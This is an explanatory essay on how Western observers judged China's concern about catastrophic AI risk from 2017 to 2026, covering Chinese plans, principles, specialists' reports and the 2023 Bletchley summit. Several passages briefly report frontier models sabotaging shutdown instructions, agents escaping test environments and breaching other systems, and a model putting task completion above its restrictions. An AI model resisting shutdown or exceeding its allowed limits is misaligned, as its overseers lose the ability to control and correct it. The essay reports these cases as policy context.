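# How Western Assessments of China's Attitude to AI Risk Changed, 2017 to 2026

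## What Western observers were judging, and who they were

In 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030. Since then, officials, researchers, companies and journalists in the United States and Europe have repeatedly asked whether China takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Their answers have changed several times, and they matter for policy. President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI development out of concern that China would gain an advantage (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Someone who believes that Chinese leaders also worry about a catastrophe has a reason to negotiate with them instead.

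Most of the answers fit one of four readings. The dismissal reading is that China ignores or dismisses catastrophic AI risk. The shared-concern reading is that Chinese scientists, and increasingly the leadership, have concerns like those of Western AI safety researchers. The positioning reading is that China uses talk of safety for status, delay or influence while racing for the lead. The different-concerns reading is that China takes AI risk seriously but ranks the risks differently and pursues different aims with AI. The readings overlap in time, and Western groups moved between them at different points.

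### The risk itself

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either through misuse, such as someone using a capable model to help build a biological weapon, or through the system's own behaviour. Most of the worry concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Matt Sheehan (2024) notes that scientists disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen, and that some people in AI policy see the subject as a distraction from harms AI already causes, such as bias in sentencing algorithms. A Chinese official who doubts the risk therefore holds a view that many Western experts share.

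Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, described how this can happen in an interview with the state newspaper Global Times (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). He said that a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, can find strategies that its developers did not anticipate, and that some of those strategies cross limits people have set. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) points to controlled tests in which frontier models sabotaged instructions to shut down. In the extreme version, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches people across most intellectual work) repeatedly improves its own design until nobody can restrain it. Milder versions have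 already occurred. Catherine Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) discusses recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments and breached other systems.

### Three questions that writers often merge

"Does China take the risk seriously?" treats a country of 1.4 billion people as one mind. It contains at least three questions, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

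- Do Chinese scientists worry about catastrophic AI risk?
- Does the Communist Party leadership worry about it?
- Do the Chinese state and Chinese companies act on the worry?

The scientists' views are the easiest to assess because they publish them. In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a major AI laboratory, argued in a co-authored paper on AGI that runaway self-improvement would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. In 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, joined the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning of large-scale loss of life and even human extinction. The scientists do not all agree, though. Sheehan reports that at a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao called AGI a distant possibility while Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

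There is much less evidence about the leadership. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Alex Colville (2024) asked Sheehan what senior Party figures understand about AI, and Sheehan answered that "we don't really know". Observers can only infer leaders' views from the experts they have contact with. Xi Jinping sent Yao a personal letter of congratulation, and Gao lectured the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, on AI in 2018, but neither fact shows what Xi or the Politburo concluded.

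The evidence of action is what regulators require, what laboratories test and what companies release. Sheehan found in 2024 that leading Chinese AI companies published relatively little safety research, unlike their American counterparts. Product tests are more direct evidence than pledges. According to Global Times, Fangcun's assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 found substantial safety improvements over earlier models, but also instances in which the model prioritized finishing its task over its restrictions. This is a single assessment by a company whose business is AI safety, and it records the model's behavior rather than its makers' intentions.

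Writers with quite different views confuse these questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, lists warnings by Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI ethicist Yi Zeng in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The three hold leading positions in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Their views therefore carry more weight than private opinion, but they are still the views of scientists and scholars, and attributing them to the government requires separate evidence. The opposite mistake, inferring a whole country's motives from those of its security apparatus, is just as common. Samm Sacks, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في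 الصين* (roughly, "What the West has not understood about AI safety in China"), says she often hears Western commentators claim that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Party.

Separating the questions also shows that some evidence fits more than one reading. Sincere alarm among Chinese scientists is compatible with both the shared-concern reading and the positioning reading, because a government can have its own reasons for giving sincere scientists a platform.

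### The word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In a 2018 speech Xi said that China must ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. If a translator writes "safe", Xi appears to want AI that does not malfunction or escape its operators' control, and a Western safety researcher would agree with him. If the translator writes "secure", he appears to be demanding AI that the Chinese state commands and no foreign power can subvert. Sheehan judged that when senior leaders used the phrase, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control.

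Context can also support the opposite reading. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Party's leaders set economic and social policy for years ahead, called for the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English version. Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". It appears in a subsection on public safety, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards, while the plenum's remarks on AI-generated content are in another section. From this placement he concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. His argument about the kind of danger they meant is sound, but it does not show that they were also thinking of loss of control, and the Party's own explanatory texts gave mixed signals on that.

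Sometimes both meanings apply to the same document. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services. The Chinese drafters' own English title uses "security requirements". CSET explains in a note that it used "safety" instead because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, and say much less about deliberate sabotage. The standard requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined what appears to be the same standard (it has the same 31 risks and the same starting date, 1 November 2025) and found violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national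 unity, at the top of the list. The translator and the critic can both be right, since the standard aims to prevent unwanted output and the drafters put political output first.

Western readers who don't know Chinese depend on such translation choices and seldom see them being made. CSET's translation of a draft Chinese AI law includes a footnote warning that the translator chose "safety" or "security" case by case. Chinese usage has also been changing. Sheehan told Colville in 2024 that Party texts had mostly used AI *anquan* to mean ideological and content security, but that over the previous year officials had begun to use the term in a sense closer to the Western one. A year later, the China Media Project warned against treating this as convergence. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary on a framework from China's most influential AI standards body partly supports both views, because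 the framework keeps the Party's focus on information content but adds the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Who makes Chinese AI policy

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced the early rules back to their origins and found little sign that Xi decides everything, though many outsiders assume he does. Xi and Party ideology set the direction and rule some options out. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies then argue over problems and remedies, and the bureaucracy turns the result into regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the drafting of the 2021 to 2023 rules, which partly explains why they focus on online content. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical principles, and the ministries for industry and for public security co-signed some of the binding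 rules.

That account dates from mid-2023, and power over AI policy has since moved upwards. Sheehan told Colville that, beginning with the generative AI rules of August 2023, the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted a more direct part in AI governance, which they had come to see as a matter of national power. The newsletter AI Safety in China later noted that an official account of a leadership meeting had, for the first time, used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI. Different parts of the state still emphasise different risks. Sacks reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security wrote about AI as a weapon of "cognitive warfare" against the Party, while a report linked to the internet regulator covered attacks on critical infrastructure and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI.

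Academics have more influence on AI policy in China than in Washington, where company executives often dominate the debate. According to Sheehan, Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate than their American counterparts, and officials drafting policy instead consult academics, who sit on the government's advisory bodies. In 2021, for example, an expert committee under the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, called for AI to remain always under human control. Nearly the same words appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. This sequence explains why specialists watch what Chinese professors write, though it does not prove that the committee persuaded Xi.

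Companies also influence the rules, but less visibly. Tencent got the charged word "deepfakes" replaced with "deep synthesis", and the regulation uses the new term. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek are listed among the drafters of the Standardization Administration of China's generative AI standard, along with universities and a research institute of the public security ministry.

### The Western observers

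Six groups have produced most of the Western assessments.

- US national security officials and commissions, the latter including the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. They deal with China as a rival, and tend to ask what it can do with AI before they ask what it fears.
- China specialists at think tanks such as Carnegie and CSET, who read the documents in Chinese and talk to the people who draft them. They are few and often write together, so two of their reports may be less independent than they look.
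- AI safety researchers and the writers on forums such as LessWrong, who know the risk from the technical side.
- AI companies, which have a commercial interest in how governments treat their Chinese competitors.
- The press, where interest rises and falls with events. After warnings from Anthropic researchers in September 2026, for example, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) brought the subject to general readers from Singapore.
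- The British and European governments. Britain invited China to its AI safety summit in 2023, and the European Union signed the same declaration there as China did.

Members of the same group can seem to disagree more than they do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", a line the China Media Project quotes and disputes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. These claims could both be true, because China could care about the risks and still keep developing AI.

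"Western opinion" here mostly means what these people have written in reports, testimony, speeches, articles and forum posts. This record gives more weight to people who write a lot. Opinion can also seem to shift because different people are writing, even if no one has changed their mind.

Repeated polls would be a useful check, but a brief search found none that asked whether China takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. The closest question is in Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). Across 25 countries, a median of 27 per cent of adults trusted China to regulate AI effectively and 60 per cent did not. In the United States, 13 per cent did and 76 per cent did not. The search found only one round of this question, so the results show no trend. The answers also seem to reflect general feelings about China. In Turkey, 55 per cent of people with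 a favourable view of China trusted it on AI, compared with 21 per cent of those with an unfavourable view.

Other surveys measure Western views of China's attitude to AI risk less directly, because respondents did not have to say what they thought Chinese scientists or leaders believed about catastrophe. Around the end of the 2010s, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* asked Americans how likely the two countries were to be able to cooperate on various AI problems. Respondents rated cooperation on making AI share human values most likely, at a mean likelihood of 48 per cent. An undated poll by the partisan America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, which concerns good faith more than fear of the technology. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*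 (2026), 36 per cent thought China was the more advanced country in AI, while 12 per cent thought the United States was. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, who placed low trust in Chinese technology companies.

### When a shift counts as driven by evidence

Western views of China can change without any change in China. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues this about the size of the American lead. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, she writes, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win, because anxiety about losing makes them overreact to selective evidence. Attitudes to risk are harder to measure than model performance, so observers can more easily misjudge them in the same way. Americans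 have also used Chinese rules to advance agendas at home. Sheehan gives the example of Senator Chuck Schumer, who called China's efforts a wake-up call when he began his push for AI regulation in 2023.

A shift in Western opinion therefore counts as driven by evidence only if it meets three conditions. First, a new Chinese document, statement or act came before the shift. Second, the people who changed their view, or who argued for the new one, cite that evidence. Third, the evidence fits one reading of China's attitude better than the rival readings.

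The last condition is the hardest to meet. China's signature on the declaration at the British summit in November 2023 was new, and Western writers cited it widely. But as Sheehan pointed out, Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making and had reason to sign whether or not they shared the concern. The signature therefore fits the shared-concern reading and the positioning reading about equally well. The Third Plenum clause comes somewhat closer to meeting the condition, because it appears beside food safety and biological hazards, which counts against the view that Chinese leaders mean only censorship when they speak of AI *anquan*.

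## The early assumption that China dismissed AI risk, and the specialists who disputed it

Between 2017 and 2022, most American writing about Chinese AI was about who would lead. Few writers asked what Chinese scientists or officials thought could go wrong, and readers could easily take this silence to mean that nobody in China was worried. A small group of researchers who read the Chinese texts, or who went to China and asked, reported that some people there were. Both groups were responding to the same plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017.

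### The 2017 plan

China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and by 1 August four specialists in Chinese technology policy had translated it into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). By 2020, the State Council wanted Chinese AI to be level with that of the most advanced countries, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, some Chinese technologies and applications were to lead the world, and the core industry was to be worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about 150 billion dollars. The State Council also wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, including for command decisions, and expected the technology to help in "maintaining social stability".

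In the same timetable, the State Council called for the first ethical norms and regulations in some fields by 2020, the first AI laws and "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025, and a fuller legal system by 2030. Near the beginning, the plan warns that AI could disrupt employment, violate privacy, unsettle the law and cause trouble between states, and tells officials to minimise these risks and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. A later section calls for an early-warning system for AI security, rules that hold designers accountable, and attention to how risky and uncertain a system is and how well people can understand why it does what it does (its interpretability). The English translation of these passages uses both "safe" and "secure" for the Chinese word *anquan*.

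Hardly any of this concerns catastrophe. The drafters wanted officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and their section on supervising AI begins with national security and the protection of secrets. The most suggestive phrase is "robot alienation", which they listed beside safety supervision as a common international problem for China to study. Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford who translated Chinese writing on AI, discussed the phrase on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). He said it could be read as an early reference to the problem of AI systems whose goals do not match human goals. That reading is possible, but the drafters did not explain the phrase, so it is weak evidence of what the government feared.

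A careful American reader of the plan in 2017 could have concluded that the Chinese government expected AI to cause problems, planned to regulate it more slowly than it built it, and worried mainly about jobs, order and national security. The plan gave no grounds for saying that China dismissed AI risk in general, and almost none for saying that the government had thought about loss of control.

### How Washington read it

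On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt spoke at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a Pentagon advisory board on innovation. In the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he says he has read the Chinese plan and calls it "pretty simple". As he describes it, China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

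The last step is a fair paraphrase, since the drafters wrote of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". The middle step is stronger than the original, in which the drafters promised a world lead by 2025 only in some technologies and applications. Schmidt did not mention the timetable for laws, ethical norms and safety assessment. He was concerned with American policy. He compared the moment to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, which had led to the creation of NASA, and asked for a national strategy, more research money and easier immigration for computer scientists.

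Journalists made Schmidt's message more military. The Washington Examiner's *Google* story opened with the claim that China's military planned to dominate the AI industry, though Schmidt had been speaking of the whole country and of both commercial and military uses. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reported that he did not like the term "arms race". Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who favoured the strategy Schmidt wanted, told Clark (2017), in *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now*, that the speech made him picture the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations and threatening to bury the West. By the end of the month CNN had published Cohen's (2017) *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*, with Work again as a source. A year later the columnist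 Ignatius (2018), in *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S*, reported that American corporate and government leaders agreed on the Sputnik comparison.

Schmidt, probably the plan's most influential American reader, was himself skeptical of warnings about AI's dangers. A State Department official in the audience asked how willing technology companies would be to accept limits on AI. Schmidt answered that the industry worried about premature regulation and that he did not know what one would regulate yet. Another questioner asked about Elon Musk's warnings of disaster and about a future contest between superintelligent systems. Schmidt put the contest in "the movie department", said that nobody was building superintelligence, and said he did not think Musk was right at all. If a Chinese executive had made such remarks, Western readers might well have cited them as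 proof that China dismissed the risk.

The most official version of this outlook came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up and Schmidt chaired. Its 756-page final report appeared in March 2021. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quoted its statement that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. The commissioners also took some dangers seriously. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) has a chapter on establishing justified confidence in AI systems and another on the risks of AI in warfare, and Klare's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021) drew attention to these concerns in an arms control journal. The commissioners doubted China's good faith, which is different from saying that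 China saw no danger, and they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because they expected Chinese and Russian commitments to be empty. But they also wanted Washington to seek a Chinese pledge that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

Explicit claims that China dismissed AI risk are hard to find in the prominent American texts of these years. A proper count would need many more texts, but the pattern is fairly clear. Schmidt did not mention the subject in his speech or his answers. The passages quoted from Work, CNN, Ignatius and the Commission are about capability and ambition. The closest to a charge of indifference came from Will Hurd, a Republican congressman from Texas, who said of the Chinese that "they don't care about civil liberties", in a discussion that Fortune (2020) reported, but he was talking about the collection of personal data. Only one of the texts,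 a 2019 newspaper column, deals directly with Chinese fears about AI, and the columnist complained that they were fake.

Readers could infer the view that China dismissed AI risk mostly from what writers left unsaid. This made the view hard to refute, because nobody prominent had asserted it and had to defend it. Even Ding, who set out to correct the belief that China had little or no discussion of AI safety, named no one who held it in his pages on the subject. He did cite The Economist in connection with the view that Chinese debate about the limits of ethical AI research was opaque.

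### The best evidence that China was not engaged

The best numerical evidence for the view that China dismissed AI risk comes from that view's leading critic, Ding (2018). In *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, Ding counted how many participants worked at Chinese institutions in three activities of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. The activities were its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, which produced a well-known set of principles for AI, its grants for AI safety research, and its open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons.

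Ding's figures look worse for China when compared with its share of the world's AI experts, which he estimated in the same report at 13.1 per cent. The last column of the table shows that share of each total.

| Activity | Participants | At Chinese institutions | Number at a 13.1 per cent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference | more than 150 | 1 | about 20 |
| Safety research grants | 37 | 0 | about 5 |
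| Autonomous weapons letter | 3,462 | 3 | about 450 |

The result does not depend on the exact share. A Tsinghua University study from the same period put China's share of the world's AI talent at about 9 per cent, which would still imply some 300 signatures. Distance and language cannot be the whole explanation either. Chinese institutions accounted for a fifth of the presentations at a major American AI conference in 2015, so their researchers could take part in Western events when the subject was AI itself.

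The counts measure something narrower than Chinese attitudes to AI risk. All three come from one organisation, whose guests, grantees and signatories depend a good deal on whom its staff know, so they are closer to one observation than to three. The grants and the letter also date from 2015, two years before the State Council's plan, so they can't show how anyone in China responded to it. Ding counted people by employer, and the one attendee at Asilomar from a Chinese institution was Andrew Ng, who worked for the search company Baidu and soon left it. Ng had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. We can learn little about Chinese concern from his attendance or from a Chinese scientist's absence.

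The letter was also a public appeal on a military question, and researchers at state universities in mainland China may have had reasons for not signing that were unrelated to its merits. All three signatories worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which fits that explanation but also fits the simpler one that Hong Kong academics had closer ties to the English-speaking world. In any case, a person can oppose autonomous weapons without believing that AI might escape human control, or believe it without opposing them.

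Ding's numbers support his conclusion that China engaged little with Western countries and institutions on AI safety. Learning whether Chinese researchers cared about the subject requires looking at what they wrote for each other, and those writings also give some support to the view that China dismissed AI risk. In the June 2023 interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding described a review of about 20 Chinese large language models released from 2020 to 2022. The developers of about half had written a section on ethics, governance or safety, mostly about bias, fairness and toxic content. He knew of exceptions, such as Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, who had argued in a China Computer Federation publication that researchers should not even touch "strong AI", a near equivalent of AGI. But Ding conceded that discussion of AGI and long-term safety was less robust and deep in China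 than in the West.

That concession is better evidence than the three counts because it comes from someone who had strong reason to find more. It supports the claim that Chinese researchers paid less attention to catastrophic risk than their Western colleagues did, but not the stronger claim that they paid none.

### What the specialists found instead

Ding organised his 2018 report around four "myths". The third was that China was winning an AI arms race; by his own rough index, China's capabilities were about half of America's. The fourth was that China had little or no discussion of AI ethics and safety. His main evidence against the fourth was a Chinese book on AI as a national strategy, published in November 2017, the month of Schmidt's speech. The research institute of the technology company Tencent wrote it with academics from a government think tank, the China Academy of Information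 and Communications Technology (CAICT). One chapter goes through the Asilomar principles in detail and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Some of those principles deal with AGI, so the Tencent and CAICT researchers had at least considered the long-term question that Western observers supposed was missing.

At the seminar that launched the book, Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua's law school, said that people should embrace AI and not worry about it too much, while Li Guobin, who headed a research institute on communication law, wanted scholars to deal with the legal and policy problems before they arose. Ding also reported that some Chinese AI leaders dismissed calls for regulation. Good evidence supports his claim that there was a debate within China.

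The Tencent book is weaker evidence about motives. In another chapter, the authors advised China to take a leading role in AI ethics and to move "from being a follower to being a leader" in legislation and in responding to AI's problems. Ding saw that they were presenting safety as a way to gain a strategic advantage. The book is therefore evidence against the view that China dismissed AI risk, but it is not enough to establish which of the other interpretations is correct.

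In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, a lecture to the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the computer scientist Tan (2018) described an "angel camp" that expects AI to bring a fourth industrial revolution and a "devil camp" that considers it more dangerous than nuclear weapons and a possible cause of a third world war. He told the legislators about a report on the malicious use of AI that Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others had published in February 2018. He also said that general AI was only in its starting phase and that existing systems were very weak at abstraction and reasoning. The legislators had therefore heard of the catastrophic view, and an eminent scientist had presented the technology behind it as remote, but we do not know what they made of it.

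### Allen's conversations in China

Gregory Allen's background was in national security. Soon after Schmidt's speech, he wrote an article about the Chinese threat to American technological leadership and called the speech a wake-up call. In the second half of 2018 he went to China four times and met foreign ministry officials, leaders of military AI research, think tank scholars and company executives. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he described a "large" gap between prevailing American commentary and what he had come to believe were the facts.

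Allen found that Chinese officials had begun to express fear of an AI arms race. In July 2018 Fu Ying, vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, said in a speech that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the threat of AI "to mankind" and that countries should cooperate to prevent it. In private, an official told Allen that states might attack each other more readily if machines did the fighting, because they would risk fewer casualties. Officials also worried that AI systems would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely. A scholar at a military think tank favoured something like arms control, though he thought it would be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. In September 2018 CAICT urged the government in a white paper to avoid AI arms races between countries.

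Allen doubted that all this was sincere. He judged that most Chinese leaders regarded military AI as inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. Chinese firms were already exporting armed drones with a good deal of autonomy. Zeng Yi, a senior executive at a Chinese defence company, said in October 2018 that no people would fight in future battles and that a cluster of AI systems might replace a human-dominated command structure. Allen thought the strongest sign of insincerity was a position paper that China had submitted to the United Nations that April. It supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have stopped almost nothing.

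Even so, Allen argued that building weapons does not prove that a state's fear of an arms race is insincere, because states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. This seems right, since two states can both dislike a race and still join it because each fears falling behind. But the argument does not establish that the fear is sincere, and Allen left that question open.

The officials in Allen's account feared that AI might start or speed up a war between states. Such a war could cause mass death, but the danger lies in how governments use AI and misread each other. Apart from Fu Ying's broad phrase about a threat to mankind, little in the account concerns AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. Allen also noted, while cautioning that evidence was limited, that Chinese AI researchers seemed to show less grassroots concern about arms races than Western researchers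 did.

### The principles of 2019 and the norms of 2021

In May 2019 a coalition that included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, leading universities, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent issued the 15 Beijing AI Principles. According to the Future of Life Institute podcast's summary, they cover privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy, call for continuous attention to safety and security, and commit the signatories to avoiding a malicious AI race. They also encourage continued research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. On catastrophic risk, this is the most important sentence in the Chinese documents of the period, because it refers to the kind of system that Western safety researchers feared and because some of the country's largest AI companies endorsed it. In June an expert committee under the science ministry issued its own principles for AI governance, with headings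 such as fairness, shared responsibility and "agile governance".

In 2021, the year of Gao Wen's paper on AGI, the same committee issued ethical norms that called for lasting human control of AI and gave people the right to stop an AI system's operation at any time. The norms have more official standing than the Beijing principles, since the committee advised a ministry, and they address control directly. But "human control" is as open to different readings as *anquan*. It can also mean that a user may refuse to deal with a chatbot, or that the state stays in command.

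None of these texts was binding. Ding said on the podcast that such statements "don't have teeth" unless governments and companies enforce them, fund research and send people to technical meetings with their foreign counterparts. He said the same of the principles of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Voluntary principles from Chinese companies are weak evidence of how seriously China took AI risk, but Western observers who accepted voluntary principles from American companies as a sign of concern had no good reason to ignore the Chinese ones.

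### Why the specialists changed so few minds

Lack of access was not the main obstacle, since the 2017 plan, including its passages on safety, was available in English three months before Schmidt spoke about it. GovAI, which published Ding's report, lists coverage of it in MIT Technology Review, Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post, and Ding later testified before Congress. Vincent (2019) covered Allen's report in The Verge, leading with the Chinese worry that a rush to put AI into weapons could accidentally start a war.

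The language barrier had some effect on Western assessments. Ding's translations from the Tencent book were available only on request, so most readers had to rely on his summary. Allen found that Chinese government bodies routinely translated and analysed American reports on AI, and he urged American policymakers to do the same with Chinese ones. In 2018, anyone who wanted to check whether Chinese scientists discussed AGI had to read Chinese or follow one or two newsletters.

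A larger reason is that few people in Washington had asked whether China took AI risk seriously. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), a Fortune interview with Ding, covered patents, the size of the workforce, face databases and attitudes to privacy, but not AI safety. Of Ding's four myths, the press was mainly interested in the one about who was winning. The specialists had encouraged this to some extent. Ding gave safety and ethics about a page and a half in a report of more than thirty pages. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) examined how far the Chinese bureaucracy could deliver on its AI ambitions. When the Future of Life Institute (2019) invited Helen Toner and Elsa Kania, two researchers at Georgetown University, to get "beyond the arms race narrative", the advertised topics were the military's ties to industry,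 human rights abuses and China's technical difficulties.

Catastrophic AI risk was also a minority interest in the United States. An official who shared Schmidt's view that superintelligence belonged in films would have considered Chinese scientists' fear of it irrelevant, or a sign of poor judgement.

People who noticed the Chinese warnings could still explain them away. Two weeks after Allen's report came out, Cheryl Chumley responded to it in a column for The Washington Times (2019). She allowed that competition in AI might lead to conflict and might call for international agreements. But she wrote that China could not fight for dominance and also ask others to hold back, and that by "pretending concerns of war" it was "simply trying to take out the competition". Allen had already addressed this objection in his report by pointing out that states often race and regret it at the same time,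 and Chumley did not answer him. Her column shows how someone who thought China was indifferent to AI risk could accept that Chinese officials were voicing fear and conclude that China was being deceitful, without considering that the officials might mean it.

The story of an AI race with China was also politically and commercially useful. Ding observed in 2019 that important actors would present China as a "Sputnik moment" to justify policies they already wanted, regardless of how strong Chinese AI was. He mentioned a leaked White House memo that gave China's progress in AI as a reason to centralise America's 5G network, though it barely connected the two. Fortune reported in 2020 that politicians and Schmidt, who had investments in AI, appeared to be stoking fear of China to win more federal money for research. Companies could use the same fear, as Sam Altman of OpenAI did in 2017 when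 he claimed that China had an AGI project. None of these people needed to say that China ignored the dangers of AI, but a rival that shared American concerns about those dangers would have seemed less threatening.

The specialists acknowledged that their findings were modest. They had shown that some Chinese scientists, lawyers and officials discussed AI's dangers, that a few discussed AGI, and that the state planned to regulate the technology. But they had not shown that the Party leadership feared a catastrophe, and they had found no binding rule or large research programme aimed at preventing one. Schmidt offered a simple summary of China's position, whereas Ding and Allen both warned against generalising about the country at all. In September 2022, at George Washington University (2022), Robert Work still described AI as part of a technological competition with China that "we must win".

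## The 2023 summit and the case that China's government shared the concern

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Western governments began to discuss catastrophic AI risk, which gave their officials a practical reason to ask what China thought of it. The British government faced the question early because it was organising a summit on the subject and had to decide whom to invite. Over the following year, China's leaders issued or signed several documents that dealt with AI safety. By August 2024, some Western specialists thought the concern had spread from Chinese scientists to the Party leadership, while others thought Beijing had found a useful subject for diplomacy.

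### The dispute over inviting China

In September 2023 the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. HuffPost UK quoted him as saying that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made the same argument a week before the summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He also spoke of an unlikely but extreme case in which humanity loses control of AI completely.

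Neither man claimed that the Chinese government was worried about this. Their argument depended on China's capability, and would have been just as strong if Beijing had been indifferent to the danger. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, went a little further. In City A.M.'s *UK minister* story, he said that the world could not safely have one method of ensuring safety for China and another for everyone else. He also said he thought it possible to bring all countries to a shared view of frontier risks, which he hoped a summit might achieve.

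Britain also had its own reasons for wanting China there. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) pointed to Sunak's ambition to lead in global AI governance. Several G7 leaders were staying away, so China's attendance would add to the summit's standing.

The loudest objections came from Sunak's own party, during a row over alleged spying in Parliament. His predecessor Liz Truss wrote to him asking him to withdraw the invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her letter, which said that Beijing had "a fundamentally different attitude to the West about AI" and saw it as a means of state control and a tool for national security. According to The Independent, she added that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that China should stay out because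 it was not part of the free world.

Air Street Press, the publication of a technology investment firm, made the objection at greater length, arguing that China regulated AI for political control and not for safety. It quoted the 2022 rules on deep synthesis, which demand "correct political direction", and the generative AI rules, which require content to reflect socialist values. It also cited Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who had written that the first goal of Chinese AI regulation was to make the technology serve the Party's agenda, particularly its control of information. It pointed as well to the state's record with disasters, including a four-month cover-up of the 2002 SARS outbreak, and to its attempts to steer international standards bodies towards its own model of the internet.

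This was largely right about the rules then in force, and Sheehan never disputed it. The record on disasters gives outsiders good reason to expect that Chinese officials would hide an AI accident, but it is less relevant than it looks, because officials who fear an accident might still hide one. Rules about chatbot content don't show what the government thinks about biological weapons or loss of control, because their drafters were dealing with a different problem.

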